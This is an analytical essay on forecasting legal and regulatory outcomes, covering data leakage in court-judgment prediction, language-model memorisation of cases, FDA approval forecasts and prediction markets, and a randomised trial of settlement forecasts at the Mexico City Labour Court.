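*Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) reviewed 171 papers published since 2014 that claimed to predict court decisions. Only 12 of them, or 7%, used information available before the decision. Those 12 papers reported scores from 56% to 79%, while some of the others reported 98% or 99%. Three more papers might have qualified, but their data were private. The 7% is approximate because the reviewers relied on each paper's description of its data and may have missed some papers.

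Much of the field competes on shared datasets made from judgments. A model tested on documents written before the judgment will probably score lower, so the work may look like a step backwards. Medvedeva and McBride worry that inflated scores will help unsuitable systems reach the market. They point to an academic tool for Italian and Bulgarian VAT disputes that lets users type in their own claims, although its developers neither trained nor tested it on such text.

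### Workers' compensation in North Carolina

In the United States, state boards decide most disputes over benefits for people injured at work. Manathunga and Doan (2026), in *Predicting Workers’ Compensation Dispute Outcomes with Large Language Models*, tested eight language models on such disputes, using North Carolina records from 1990 to 2024. They gave each model either the list of issues to be resolved or the full findings of fact, and asked whether the worker had won.

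None of the models did well with only the issues. With the findings, accuracy was generally above 80%, and in 86% of 14,225 cases the majority answer of the eight models matched the outcome a human reader had recorded. The study assumes that the parties could know the findings in advance, but also notes that the facts usually emerge at the hearing. The findings appear in the same record as the award, and Manathunga and Doan remark that someone reading them "may get a sense of what is likely to happen". An insurer would decide whether to reject a claim before the hearing, when it could rely on little more than the issues.

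This is weaker evidence of leakage than the Strasbourg comparison. Only 6,103 records listed the issues, so the two tests covered different sets of cases. Older statistical methods, trained on part of the records, also did about equally well with either text, though they should have done better with the findings if the wording revealed the result. They may have done well on the issues because they had learned from training how often workers win in different kinds of dispute. The language models had no such training, and a short list of issues gave them little information, so the findings may have helped them partly by adding more information, whether or not it revealed the result.

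### Models that have already read the ruling

In all these examples, the leakage came from the document researchers gave the model. A language model may also have learned the outcome during training, if its training data included the judgment, news reports about it or later cases that cite it. Giving such a model only the original application would not make the test fair, because it might identify the case and reproduce the outcome from its training data.

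A high score does not show whether this happened. Ortega, Joshi and Borkowski (2025), in *Large-language memorization during the classification of United States Supreme Court Cases*, had models sort 8,419 Supreme Court decisions into 15 subjects, and the best got 82% right. The task did not involve outcomes, but it raises the same difficulty because the decisions are well-known public documents. A model could have reached the right answer by analysing the text or by recalling what others had written about the case.

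One way to check whether a model is relying on memory is to disguise the cases. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) describes replacing the names and citations in a legal text with plausible invented ones while keeping the facts unchanged. If a model does much worse on the disguised version, it may have been remembering the original. This method can fail with famous cases, since a model might still recognise *Chatrie* from a bank robbery and a warrant served on Google. Disguising a case may also remove information that a forecaster could legitimately use. At the Strasbourg court, the name of the country helps because some states violate certain rights far more often than others.

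Manathunga and Doan removed names, dates and places, then asked two of their models to identify a sample of the cases by number, year and parties. Neither could. This is some reassurance that the models were not recalling the outcomes, and obscure benefit disputes are also less likely than Supreme Court cases to have attracted much commentary. But a model might reproduce a dispute's outcome from its training data even if it cannot name the parties, and the researchers did not run this check on the other six models.

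It is safer to use only cases decided after the model's training ended, as Stiglitz did for the Supreme Court by choosing a model released before the term began. Manathunga and Doan tried to find such cases but could not, mainly because developers updated the models so often.

### What classification is good for

Sorting past judgments can be useful even if it predicts nothing. Medvedeva and colleagues suggest that it could identify which facts and arguments matter to a court, and perhaps reveal inconsistency or bias. Aletras's model, for instance, learned without expert help that complaints about long prison sentences rarely succeed as claims of inhuman treatment, which matches the Court's case law. Nobody can read every judgment the Court has published, but a classifier can direct researchers to cases where similar facts led to different results.

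These patterns can have more than one explanation. In one experiment, a classifier given only the judges' surnames predicted 65% of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. This could mean that some judges are more willing to find violations, or just that they hear different kinds of case. Similarly, a phrase that often appears in judgments against governments may describe something that persuaded the judges, or it may be one they habitually use after deciding. Someone has to read the cases to learn which explanation is right.

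### Testing on undecided cases

According to Medvedeva and McBride, the most reliable test is to predict the outcomes of cases that are still pending, then wait for the court to rule. The model should have only the documents that its intended user would have at that stage. For someone considering an application to Strasbourg, these are their own account and the rulings of their national courts, often in a language other than English.

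The test would also have to include applications that the Court rejects without a full judgment. Aletras and colleagues report that in 2015 the Court rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications and gave 891 judgments on the merits. A model trained only on cases that reached judgment has no training data from the stage at which most applicants fail. The Court does not publish most of the rejected applications, so researchers would need to get them from applicants or their lawyers.

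A test for applicants whose complaints have already gone to the government would be easier to run. The Court sent governments 7,681 applications in 2020, so researchers would avoid the shortage of cases that makes Supreme Court forecasts hard to assess. The main obstacle is the wait, since a model could be obsolete by the time the Court rules. Researchers could shorten the wait by choosing applications that have been pending for years and that the Court is likely to decide soon. They would need to record each forecast before the ruling, stop updating the model, and track settlements and withdrawals. They would also need to keep each forecast from the parties until the case ended, since a discouraging one might lead an applicant to settle.

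## Drug approvals: forecasts that decide what the regulator sees

Most experimental drugs fail without an official decision because the companies developing them give up before asking the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval. A forecast of what the FDA would decide can therefore affect whether a company applies, years before the agency has anything to decide.

A company normally tests a drug in three phases. Phase I checks safety and dosage in a small group of people, phase II looks at whether the drug works in a larger group, and phase III tries to confirm both in a large population. The company can then apply for approval. According to TheraRadar's *PDUFA Calendar*, the FDA aims to decide within ten months of accepting an application, or six months if it gives the drug priority. It may approve the drug, extend the review, or send a complete response letter explaining why it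 won't approve the drug yet. The company can fix the problems and apply again.

### Three events that studies call success

Some studies predict whether a trial will succeed, meaning that the drug meets the main goal, or endpoint, that researchers set in advance. The success rate varies so much by phase, disease and endpoint that a single average would be of little use. Other studies predict whether a drug will move to the next phase, which depends on the company's choices as well as the results. *CTP-LLM* (Reinisch, He and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 30% to 40% of phase II trials and 60% to 70% of phase III trials lead to the next stage. Fewer than 20% of drugs that enter phase I are approved.

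The FDA's decision on a submitted application is a third target, with a much higher base rate. The blog Live in the Future gives a historical approval rate of 85.3%, and an AI forecasting system described in *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used about 85% for decisions in 2026. The rate is high partly because companies seldom apply when they expect to fail.

The Pharma Letter's *GlobalData claims 85% accuracy in AI-driven approval forecasting* (2025) reports the analytics company's claim of 85.4% accuracy for a model that estimates whether experimental drugs will win US approval. The figure means little unless we know which drugs it covers, because always predicting approval would do about as well for submitted applications, and always predicting failure would be right more than 80% of the time for drugs entering phase I.

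A single drug can fail on one of these targets and succeed on another. In September 2026 the FDA approved zilurgisertib for a very rare disease in which bone grows outside the skeleton, although the main trial, in phase II, had missed its primary endpoint. The drug reduced the number of new bone lesions by 81%, but so few patients developed any that chance could have explained the difference. But it also reduced the volume of new bone by more than 99%, which chance could not plausibly explain. Someone who correctly predicted that the trial would miss its endpoint, and inferred that the FDA would reject the drug, would have been wrong about the decision.

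### The accuracy record

Lo, Siah and Wong (2017), in *Machine Learning with Statistical Imputation for Predicting Drug Approvals*, trained models on data from 2003 to 2015 covering several thousand drug-disease pairs, 15 disease groups and more than 140 features. They filled gaps in the records with statistical estimates instead of discarding drugs with missing data.

Their best-known result is an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.81 for predicting whether drugs in phase III would eventually win approval. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen successful drug higher than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike accuracy, the AUC does not rise just because one outcome is common. But it measures only the ranking, so halving all the model's probabilities would not change it, even if that left the model badly calibrated.

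The drug company Novartis later held an internal contest to improve on the MIT group's work, with more than 50 teams from 25 offices. *Predicting drug approvals* (Siah, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) reports that the two winning models reached AUCs of 0.88 and 0.84, compared with 0.78 for the MIT baseline. A company that builds such a model can also decide which of its own drugs to abandon, and nobody can then check whether the forecasts for those drugs were right.

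Scores that depend on the base rate can make a weak model look strong. Cho, Gluckman and Lo, in *Predicting Clinical Trial Outcomes from US Patent Data*, used a language model to predict trial outcomes from patents. For phase I, the AUC was only 0.60, but the F1 score was 0.96. F1 combines the share of predicted successes that were real with the share of real successes the model found. In a sample where 92% of drugs succeed, a rule that calls every drug a success also scores 0.96. The AUC rose to 0.72 for phase III, so patents contained some useful information, though less than Lo and colleagues' features.

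Reinisch and colleagues avoided the base-rate problem by using equal numbers of successes and failures, so guessing would have been 50% accurate. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on trial protocols, the plans that researchers write before a trial starts, and removed information that became available only later. The model was 67% accurate across all phases, and a version trained only on phase III trials was 75% accurate at predicting approval.

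That 25-point lead would shrink in practice. Suppose the model correctly predicts 75% of successes and 75% of failures. If 65% of phase III trials lead to approval, the model is still 75% accurate, but always predicting success is 65% accurate, so the model's lead falls to ten points.

*Use Artificial Intelligence to Predict Regulatory Approval*, which Fuerte, Kim and colleagues presented at a conference in May 2026, reported a much higher score. They gave two small OpenAI models the published papers from 208 phase III cancer trials that began between 1990 and 2021. The FDA had approved the drug in 79 cases. The models classified all 79 correctly, along with 84.5% to 92.3% of the others, depending on the setup. The best setup made about ten mistakes, for an accuracy of 95%, compared with 62% for never predicting approval.

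The models had access to the trial results and may have learned from their training data which drugs the FDA had approved, so these were not forecasts in the usual sense. Leakage from training data also affects tests on published court rulings. The 129 cases without an approval probably also include drugs for which nobody applied. If so, the models were partly identifying failed trials of drugs the FDA never had to decide on.

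Memory may matter less than this suggests, at least for more obscure questions. *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) tested six open models on ranking drug targets, the molecules a drug might act on to treat a disease, and compared each model's performance before and after its training cutoff. The AUC fell by at most 0.035, so the models were mostly judging plausibility rather than recalling results. But they did no better than a simple count of past trials, and approvals of well-known cancer drugs are much easier to remember than the prospects of an untested target.

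### Forecasts recorded before the decision

Chen and colleagues avoided both kinds of leakage by asking an AI system about events that had not happened yet. For example, on Thursday 24 September 2026, the system predicted what the FDA would have announced about zilurgisertib by 22:30 on Friday. The target date for the decision was Saturday.

The system started from the 85% base rate, lowered it sharply because of the missed endpoint, and raised it a little because the disease was rare and severe. This gave a 57% chance of approval, 39% of refusal and 4% of an extension. The system then multiplied each figure by the chance that the news would be public in time, which gave 51% for an announced approval and 30% for no announcement. Two improved versions put an announced approval at 55% and 56%. The company announced the approval at 19:00 on the Friday.

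On the decision itself, the system's 57% forecast scored worse than the base rate would have, with a Brier score of 0.18 against 0.02. It would take many such forecasts to tell whether lowering the estimate was a mistake, since an event with a 57% chance should happen more often than not. Chen and colleagues published this forecast after the outcome was known, so it may not be typical of the system's work. It is close to a held-back forecast, which its makers record but don't show before the decision to anyone who could act on it. The FDA had spent months on its review by then, so the forecast almost certainly had no effect.

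The system's research also found that counting results too early can overstate the approval rate. In earlier cases with a weekend target date, all six approvals were public by the Friday night, but only two of six refusals were. A count that night would have given six approvals in eight decisions, or 75%, when the true share was half.

Prediction markets also provide forecasts made before the FDA decides. Webull reports that Kalshi launched 13 contracts with AppliedXL, a company that tracks biomedical data, each paying $1 if the FDA approves a particular drug. Fierce Biotech's *Betting on biotech* put the total staked on all of Kalshi's biotech contracts at less than $50,000, a tiny fraction of what traders staked on the Supreme Court's tariff case.

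Some Polymarket contracts that traders priced as near-certain have fallen to zero, including one in June 2026 on a drug from the Swedish company Camurus. One in 20 contracts priced at 95 cents should end up worthless, so a few such failures are not evidence of bad forecasting. A proper test would take every contract's price a fixed number of days before the decision and compare the Brier score of those prices with that of the base rate. Live in the Future used public approval rates and trial data to price one pending Kalshi contract, on a treatment for multiple myeloma, at 83 to 89 cents. A market adds little information if its prices are no more accurate than estimates of this kind.

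### What happens when companies drop the weakest drugs

Suppose companies have 100 drugs ready to submit, and the FDA would approve 70 of them. A model rates 60 drugs as strong, of which the FDA would approve 54, and 40 as weak, of which it would approve 16. If the companies submit all 100, the model is right about 54 strong drugs and 24 weak ones, so its accuracy is 78%.

Now suppose the companies believe the model's predictions and drop the 40 weak drugs, including 16 that the FDA would have approved. The FDA approves 54 of the remaining 60, so selection alone raises its approval rate from 70% to 90%. The model's accuracy also rises to 90%, but always predicting approval would do equally well, so these decisions are no longer evidence that the model has skill.

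The next model's predictions depend on how its builders treat the missing applications. If they leave them out, the training data will contain six refusals instead of 30, and no weak drugs. If they count them as failures, the model will predict that weak drugs always fail, although 40% of them would have been approved.

| What the data include | Share approved | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of always predicting the commonest outcome |
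|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 drugs, all submitted | 70% | 78% | 70% |
| Only the 60 submitted drugs | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 60 submitted drugs, with 40 dropped ones counted as failures | 54% | 94% | 54% |

The last row makes the model look best, because every drug that a company drops because of its forecast counts as a correct prediction. Real datasets use similar coding. Reinisch and colleagues counted a drug that stopped after phase III as a failure, whatever the reason. *DrugReasoner*, a language model that judges molecules by comparing them with similar ones, sorts them only into approved and unapproved. These labels are reasonable for predicting which drugs will reach the market, but they cannot show what the FDA would have decided about the drugs that companies dropped.

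### Do forecasts affect which drugs get funded?

Forecasters intend their predictions to influence which drugs get funded. MIT Sloan's *Using data science to forecast clinical trial outcomes* (2019) presented Lo and colleagues' work as a way to "de-risk" portfolios and said the software would be free to use. Cho and colleagues suggest that better forecasts could bring more capital into drug development, so forecasts need not cause projects to be dropped. Kalshi argues that its odds can help investors decide which drugs to fund, according to Michigan Public's *Kalshi and Polymarket bets on clinical trials criticized as 'ghastly'* (2026). Integrity Research's *AppliedXL Partners with Kalshi to Launch Biotech Prediction Markets Pilot* reports that investment teams already evaluate drug programmes using AppliedXL's platform, which includes the company's own estimates of drugs' chances.

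This is evidence that the forecasts are used, but we can only infer that they affect which drugs reach the FDA. The studies described here measured the forecasts' accuracy, not whether anyone funded, dropped or submitted a drug because of them. Disappointing trial results both lower the forecast and give a company reason to stop, so a cancellation after a low forecast is weak evidence that the forecast caused it. A large company could run a better test by showing the forecasts to a random half of the committees that review its drugs, then comparing which projects each half continued.

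A company can also react to a forecast by changing the trial. In Reinisch and colleagues' model, the rules for choosing participants influenced the prediction most, followed by the brief description of the study and then the drug itself. Changing the rules might improve the trial, but rewording the description would change only the forecast.

### Public odds on trials that are still running

Public odds could affect a trial even if the company ignores them. Windisch, in *Clinical Trial Prediction Markets*, imagines a hospital whose first five patients all do badly by chance. A member of staff bets against the drug, the odds fall, and patients elsewhere decline to join because they think the drop reflects the whole trial. Melinda Chu, a doctor who has helped run clinical trials, told Fierce Biotech that a small company needing 20 patients to get its next round of funding might find only 16.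 The trial could then fail for lack of participants or money even if the drug worked, which would make the forecast self-fulfilling.

Neither Windisch nor Chu gives a case where this has happened, but the mechanism is plausible. FDA guidance already restricts access to interim results because knowing them can change how people run a trial. These markets also hold so little money that a fairly small bet might move the odds.

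Windisch proposes banning bets while a trial is still recruiting. Kalshi says it offers bets only on late-stage trials, after participants have been chosen. This should prevent most of the harm, but patients could still leave early and staff could still interfere. David Tsai, who runs trials at a biotech company, told Michigan Public that a pharmacist with a bet on the result could alter how fast a patient receives an infusion. Endpoint Arena, a smaller market that uses play money, focuses on phase II trials, and its own AI model sets the opening odds. Its chief executive suggests that patients could consult the odds when deciding whether to take part, but Windisch fears that this could distort a trial.

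### The published rejection letters

The FDA could react to forecasts too, but there is no good evidence that it does. Its own forecasting has a different purpose. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Begins Building Pharma Industry Activity Prediction Tool* describes models of how much drug development the industry will undertake, which the agency wants to use to plan hiring and calculate the fees it charges companies. If companies began to drop more drugs because of forecasts, the agency would have to account for that in its models.

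The agency has affected forecasting more directly by publishing its complete response letters, which it began doing in 2025. Before then, outsiders depended largely on what companies chose to reveal about a refusal. A company preparing an application can now read why the FDA turned down similar ones and check its own for the same faults.

The letters also give forecasters better data. If the data show only that the FDA refused a drug, a model can't distinguish a problem at a factory from a failure to show that the drug works. The letters make that distinction possible, and a company can often fix a factory problem without another large trial. They also reveal refusals that might otherwise be missing from the data. They cannot fill the larger gap, which comes from applications that companies never submit.

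If companies learn from the letters, some kinds of refusal should become rarer, and a model trained on old letters will then predict too many of them. The letters could also harm small companies. Michael Abrams, a consultant, suggested to Fierce Biotech that a startup could lose investors within hours of its letter appearing in the press. A company that runs out of money cannot reapply, so a refusal the FDA meant as temporary would become permanent.

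Abrams gave no example, and both effects remain inferences. Researchers could look for them by comparing how often companies repeated known faults, and how often small companies reapplied, before and after publication began, but they would have to account for other changes at the agency. BioPharma Dive reported in 2026 that the FDA had no permanent commissioner and the Senate might not confirm the president's nominee before the midterm elections. New leadership could change how readily the FDA refuses drugs, which would affect the letters and the accuracy of any model trained on them.

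## Civil lawsuits: a randomised trial in Mexico City and the cases that settle

When a company drops a drug, outsiders rarely learn what the FDA would have decided. Civil lawsuits leave a better record of the cases that drop out. The plaintiff, who brings the suit, and the defendant can settle at any point before the court rules, usually for a payment, and court files often record the settlement. In Mexico City, researchers also ran an experiment of the kind missing from the drug studies. They gave forecasts to some parties but not others and compared what happened.

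### How predictable an ordinary lawsuit is

Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, studied 102,721 civil cases filed in federal and state courts across 12 US states between 1996 and 2022. At each filing, their model estimated the probability that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, using only what was on the record by then. The researchers removed the document that recorded the outcome and everything else filed on or after its date. They trained the model on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the rest. This avoids the leakage that inflated many scores for the Strasbourg court.

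A language model first extracted facts from each document, such as the area of law, the types of party and the damages claimed. The system also converted the text into a list of numbers to find the most similar earlier cases and calculate how often plaintiffs had won them. The five most useful inputs were all win rates of this kind. Knowing the judge and the law firms added little, perhaps because the filings and the similar cases already reflected their influence.

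The model was right for 61% of filings, compared with 45% for always predicting settlement, the most common outcome in the test set. These percentages count filings rather than cases, so a lawsuit with 50 documents counts 50 times as much as a lawsuit with one. A version that used only basic facts, without the text or the records of judges and law firms, was right for 58%. When the researchers trained the model on data from some states and tested it on data from others, its accuracy fell to 54%.

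The model was much more accurate when it gave an outcome a high probability. When it gave a plaintiff win a probability above 90%, it was right 97% of the time, and when it gave a plaintiff loss a probability that high, it was right 95% of the time. But it made such forecasts for only about one filing in twenty.

Many parties settle privately and tell the court only that they are dropping the case. The researchers had to count these cases as plaintiff losses, so a defendant who read "95% chance of a plaintiff loss" as a 95% chance of paying nothing could be badly wrong. Cases counted as settlements made up 34% of their sample, while an earlier study of two federal districts put the share of settlements at about two-thirds. Some settlements may have been easy to forecast, though, because one input recorded whether a filing described a settlement as pending.

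Among cases of similar length, forecasts did not become more accurate as evidence and rulings accumulated. Long cases were already hard to predict at the first filing. The cases that were easy to predict ended early, so hard ones made up a growing share of those still open.

### Why clear cases should settle

George Priest and Benjamin Klein gave the classic explanation for this kind of sorting in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). Suppose a plaintiff sues for $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $15,000. The plaintiff sees a 60% chance of winning, so they expect to gain $60,000 minus costs, or $45,000, from a trial. The defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at 40%, so they expect to lose $40,000 plus costs, or $55,000. Any settlement between $45,000 and $55,000 leaves both sides better off than they expect to be after a trial. If the plaintiff saw a 75% chance instead,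 they would want at least $60,000, which is more than the defendant would pay.

In general, the parties go to trial when

(p₁ − p₂) × J > c₁ + c₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the plaintiff's chance, J is the sum at stake, and c₁ and c₂ are their trial costs. It is disagreement that prevents a settlement, and the parties have more room to disagree about a close case. Each side judges the merits with some error. If the law and the evidence clearly favour one side, a modest error hardly changes the estimate. In a close case, the same error can make a likely loss look like a likely win. Trials should therefore consist mostly of close cases, and Priest and Klein argued that, if both sides had equal amounts at stake, plaintiffs would tend to win about half of them.

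This selection can make a good forecaster score badly. Suppose a forecaster knows the plaintiff's true chance of winning each of 100 disputes and always names the likelier winner.

| Plaintiff's chance | Disputes | Plaintiff wins if all are tried | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 3 | 27 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 90% | 30 | 27 | 27 |
| All disputes | 100 | 50 | 74 |

If all 100 go to trial, the forecaster is right 74% of the time. If both sides see the forecasts and settle the 60 clear disputes, only the 40 even ones reach trial, and the forecaster is right in 20 of them, or 50%. The Brier score worsens from 0.154 to 0.25, although the forecaster knows as much as before. In the drug example, selection raised accuracy instead, because the companies dropped the drugs that were harder for the model to predict.

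Plaintiffs win half the trials both before and after the clear cases settle, so a researcher who looked only at win rates would not notice that those cases had settled.

The example assumes that parties with even odds still go to trial. But if both sides fully believed the 50% forecast, they would agree on what the claim was worth and settle too. They might refuse because each thinks it has information that the model lacks. The number of cases a forecast removes from court therefore depends on how much people believe it, as well as on how clear the cases are.

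### Two tests without an experiment

Stiglitz tested Priest and Klein's argument with forecasts from the model that correctly predicted 82% of the cases in the Supreme Court's 2024 term. Forecasts test the argument better than win rates do, because a 50% win rate could come from close cases or from an equal mix of sure winners and sure losers. The predicted chances of reversal clustered a little above one half, with an average of about 65%, and very few cases looked certain for either side. Stiglitz concludes that the results largely support the argument, and attributes the tilt towards reversal to the way the justices choose their cases.

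The support is weaker than it looks. If the justices prefer difficult questions, few of the cases they choose would be sure losers, even if nobody ever settled. A model with no information about individual cases would also put every forecast near the overall reversal rate. Stiglitz's model had more information, but its probabilities may have been too cautious, which would make some cases look closer than they were. Stiglitz notes that a better test would compare these cases with those that ended in the appeals courts. That comparison would need several more years of data.

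Ordinary lawsuits only partly fit the argument. Lera and colleagues measured uncertainty by how evenly the model spread its probability over the three outcomes. Among the most predictable filings, about a quarter came from cases that settled. The share rose to more than half at low to moderate uncertainty, then fell to about a third among the least predictable filings. Priest and Klein's theory can explain why very uncertain cases settle less often, but implies the clearest cases should settle most.

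One explanation is that many clear cases involve no bargaining. Companies bring large numbers of routine claims in state courts, often against people without lawyers. A defendant who never responds loses by default, and a judge may dismiss a hopeless claim before the defendant has any reason to offer money.

Part of the pattern also comes from how the researchers measured uncertainty. The model rarely gave a probability near one to any outcome except a win or a loss, so few of its most confident forecasts could be for cases that settled. In its least certain forecasts, it gave each outcome a probability of about one third, and about a third of those cases did settle. Measuring only the uncertainty between winning and losing would remove this problem, but the data would still omit disputes that people resolved before anyone sued, which may include the clearest ones.

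Both tests also share a deeper limitation. The parties had their own private expectations, which the researchers could neither see nor change.

### The trial in Mexico City

*Information and Bargaining through Agents* (Sadka, Seira and Woodruff, 2018) reports a trial that changed those expectations in live cases at the Mexico City Labour Court. Nearly all the court's cases came from workers who claimed an employer had dismissed them without severance pay, which by law is at least 90 days' wages. Mexico has no unemployment insurance, so severance matters a great deal to someone looking for work. The court received more than 35,000 cases a year and finished fewer than 30,000. About 55% settled, compared with roughly 80% of similar cases in the United States and 90% in Sweden.

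Both sides were overconfident. In the first surveys, workers put their own chance of winning at 79% on average, and employers' lawyers put theirs at 68%, for a total of 147%. Judging by past cases, the workers' chance was 41%. Many workers did not know what their own lawsuits asked for. More than half of those who won a judgment never collected anything, because employers hid assets, went bankrupt or paid bribes.

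The researchers built a model they called the calculator, first from 2,158 concluded cases and later from 5,005. It used facts in the initial filing, such as the worker's wage, length of service, industry and claims, to estimate how the case would end and how much the worker would recover. A trained member of the team gave the parties one printed sheet and explained it for about five minutes. The team warned them that the figures were averages from past cases and could be wrong for their case.

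The trial had three phases. The figures in the table come from the working paper's October 2020 revision.

| Phase | Who could receive a forecast | Unit of randomisation | Settled without a forecast | Increase with a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: March to May 2016 | Parties at hearings in one subcourt, at any stage of a case | Case | 6% on the day | About 5 points |
| 2: October 2016 to February 2017 | Parties at first hearings in five subcourts | Day | 16% on the day | 3.9 points |
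| 3: May 2017 to August 2018 | Dismissed workers who had not yet sued | Day | 39% within two months | 6.4 points |

The final version, *Information and bargaining through agents* (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2024), reports that the forecasts nearly doubled settlement rates. In *Bargaining through Agents* (2025), a podcast from Oxford's Centre for the Study of African Economies, Seira says same-day settlement rose from 6% to 11%, which matches the first phase. In the second phase, the rate rose by a similar number of percentage points but from a higher base, so the relative increase was about a quarter. In the 2020 revision, the second-phase increase fell just short of statistical significance even at the lenient 10% level.

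The researchers compared everyone assigned to receive a forecast with everyone who was not, whether or not the parties accepted it. In the first phase, nobody received the forecast in a fifth of the cases assigned to get one. This method prevents a bias that would arise if the parties most willing to settle were also the most willing to take the forecast, but it understates the effect on people who saw it.

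The content of the sheet also changed between phases. In the first phase, both sides saw the same figures: the worker's minimum legal entitlement, the probability and expected payment for each of five possible endings, and the share of cases still open after three years. In the second phase, on the advice of the court's conciliators, each side saw the expected settlement and a warning specific to that side. Workers saw how often people like them had collected nothing, and employers saw the average amount that winning workers had collected. The second phase therefore tested a forecast that gave each side a reason to settle, rather than a neutral summary of its prospects.

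### Why the worker had to be there

Workers attended only 18% of the hearings in the first two phases, usually leaving matters to their lawyers. When the worker was present, the forecast raised the same-day settlement rate by 15.5 percentage points in the first phase, from 19%, and by 14.1 points in the second, from 27%. The forecast had almost no effect when only the lawyer came.

Workers who attend might have cases that are easier to settle. To check this, Sadka and colleagues used the hearing times, which the court assigned at random. Workers were more likely to attend the earliest and latest hearings of the day. When the researchers used this variation to correct for differences between workers who attended and those who didn't, the result hardly changed. The correction is valid only if the hearing time affects settlement through attendance alone. The researchers could not prove this,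 but among cases without a forecast, the hearing time did not predict settlement when the worker was absent.

The effect appeared only among workers with private lawyers, for whom it reached 19 points when the worker was present. Private lawyers typically charged about 2,000 pesos ($100) to file a case and took 30% of whatever the worker recovered. A lawyer with 30 open cases can take a risk on each one and wait years for a large award, but a worker who has just lost a job has only one case and may need the money now. The lawyer may therefore prefer to keep fighting when the client would do better to settle, and so has a reason not to tell the client about a discouraging forecast.

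The researchers infer this, but they did not observe lawyers talking to their clients. Some lawyers may have passed the forecast on badly, or their clients may not have trusted it second-hand. The comparison with public lawyers, who earn a salary and charge clients nothing, is also uncertain because public lawyers handled only about a tenth of the cases.

Most of the extra settlements would not otherwise have happened within three and a half years. The researchers checked the court's records again after about 42 months, when it had resolved almost 90% of the cases. If the forecast had only made workers settle earlier, the difference between the groups should have faded by then. Where the worker had been present, the forecast still raised the settlement rate by 11 points, compared with 13 on the day of the hearing. Where the worker had been absent, the settlement rate without a forecast had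 climbed from 11% to 44%, and the forecast still made no difference.

### What the workers received

The forecast mainly replaced workers' defeats with settlements. By 2020, cases assigned to receive the forecast were about 6.5 percentage points more likely to have settled and about 7 points less likely to have ended in a judgment that gave the worker nothing. The share of workers who won a judgment barely changed.

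Whether workers gained on average depends on how one counts the money. The forecast had no significant effect on the average amount in pesos, after the researchers subtracted private lawyers' fees, discounted later payments and capped the largest awards. The effect was positive and significant when they used a mathematical transformation that gives differences among small sums more weight than differences among large ones. Both results can be true. Suppose ten workers each have a 10% chance of winning 100,000 pesos. If all go to trial, on average one will receive 100,000 and nine will receive nothing. If each settles for 8,000, the total falls from 100,000 to 80,000, but nine of the ten are better off.

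The actual payments showed some of this pattern, with fewer treated workers at either extreme. The peso comparison also counted judgments at the amount awarded, even though many employers never paid, so it probably understated the benefit of settling. The published version concludes that the forecasts appear to have made most workers better off. Two months later, workers in the third phase who had received a forecast were also about 7% less likely to report that they lacked food or could not pay for basic services, though they were not significantly happier.

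### How the forecast caused the settlements

Forecasts were assigned at random, so differences between the cases cannot easily explain the result. This is much stronger evidence than the timing of the importers' lawsuits in the tariff case or the cancellation of a drug project after a discouraging prediction.

The research team's attention might still have encouraged people to settle, whatever was on the sheet. To test this, the researchers later gave some parties a leaflet that advertised the court's free conciliation service but contained no forecast. It had no effect. According to J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, the first phase divided 1,097 cases into three groups. In an early summary for the website VoxDev, the researchers report that parties in the third group met with a conciliator instead of receiving a forecast, and that their same-day settlement rate rose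 by five points, as much as with the forecast.

Workers in the third phase initially gave themselves an 89% chance of winning, and the forecast lowered this by only six percentage points on average. Seven in ten did not lower their estimate at all. The parties also did not simply adopt the calculator's figure as a fair price. Only 29% of settlements in the treated group fell within 25% of the predicted amount, compared with 24% in the control group. It seems that a forecast can start a negotiation, or help a few hesitant people decide, without persuading most of its readers that it is right.

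The trial is therefore a clear example of a performative prediction. The sheet estimated the chance that a worker would end up with nothing, and workers who saw it were less likely to end up with nothing, so that part of the forecast was self-defeating. The sheet's estimate of the chance of settlement made settlement more likely. This was a selection effect, meaning that the forecasts changed which cases reached a judge. The researchers gave the forecasts to the parties and not to the judge, and there is no sign that the judges ruled differently.

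The researchers also calculated forecasts for the control cases, which worked like held-back forecasts because the parties never saw them. Comparing the calculator's accuracy in the two groups would show how much its use had changed that accuracy. In the terms of the distribution map, the control group shows how cases end when nobody sees the model's output, and the treated group shows how they end when some parties do.

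### When every party has a forecast

The trial involved a small share of the court's cases, and the parties received the forecast free from a neutral source. The effects could differ if every party received one. Sadka and colleagues note that more dismissed workers might then go to court, which would offset some of the reduction in the backlog. A smaller backlog would also shorten the wait for a judgment, which would weaken one of the reasons to settle. Private lawyers could ignore an occasional forecast, but they would have to prepare clients for one if it came in every case.

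The calculator's forecasts also reflect past injustice. Workers in the historical cases recovered on average only about half of what the law entitled them to, partly because employers evaded payment. The researchers accept that their forecasts assume such conditions will continue, but argue that workers still make better decisions when they know how the court works in practice. That is reasonable for one worker, but if thousands accept small settlements because earlier workers recovered little, those settlements will become training data for the next model and keep its forecasts low. This would be a version of the legal endogeneity that Alexander described, and a trial of this size could not detect it.

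Gans (2024), in *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations*, models parties who have to buy their forecasts from a company that can predict the trial perfectly. A plaintiff who buys the prediction will reveal good news and hide bad news. But if the defendant knows about the purchase, they can infer from the plaintiff's silence that the news is bad, so both sides learn the answer whichever one pays.

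Suppose $100,000 is at stake, both sides put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 50%, and their trial costs are equal. Without the prediction, they settle for $50,000. With it, the plaintiff has an equal chance of getting $100,000 or nothing, which is also worth $50,000 on average, so neither side has a reason to pay for the prediction. If the plaintiff believes the chance is 60% and the defendant believes it is 40%, they may still settle for $50,000, but each expects the prediction to improve its position by $10,000. Overconfident parties therefore want the forecasts that would correct their overconfidence. Gans suggests that sellers will prefer subscriptions to charging for each case, partly because the parties could settle early to avoid a per-case fee.

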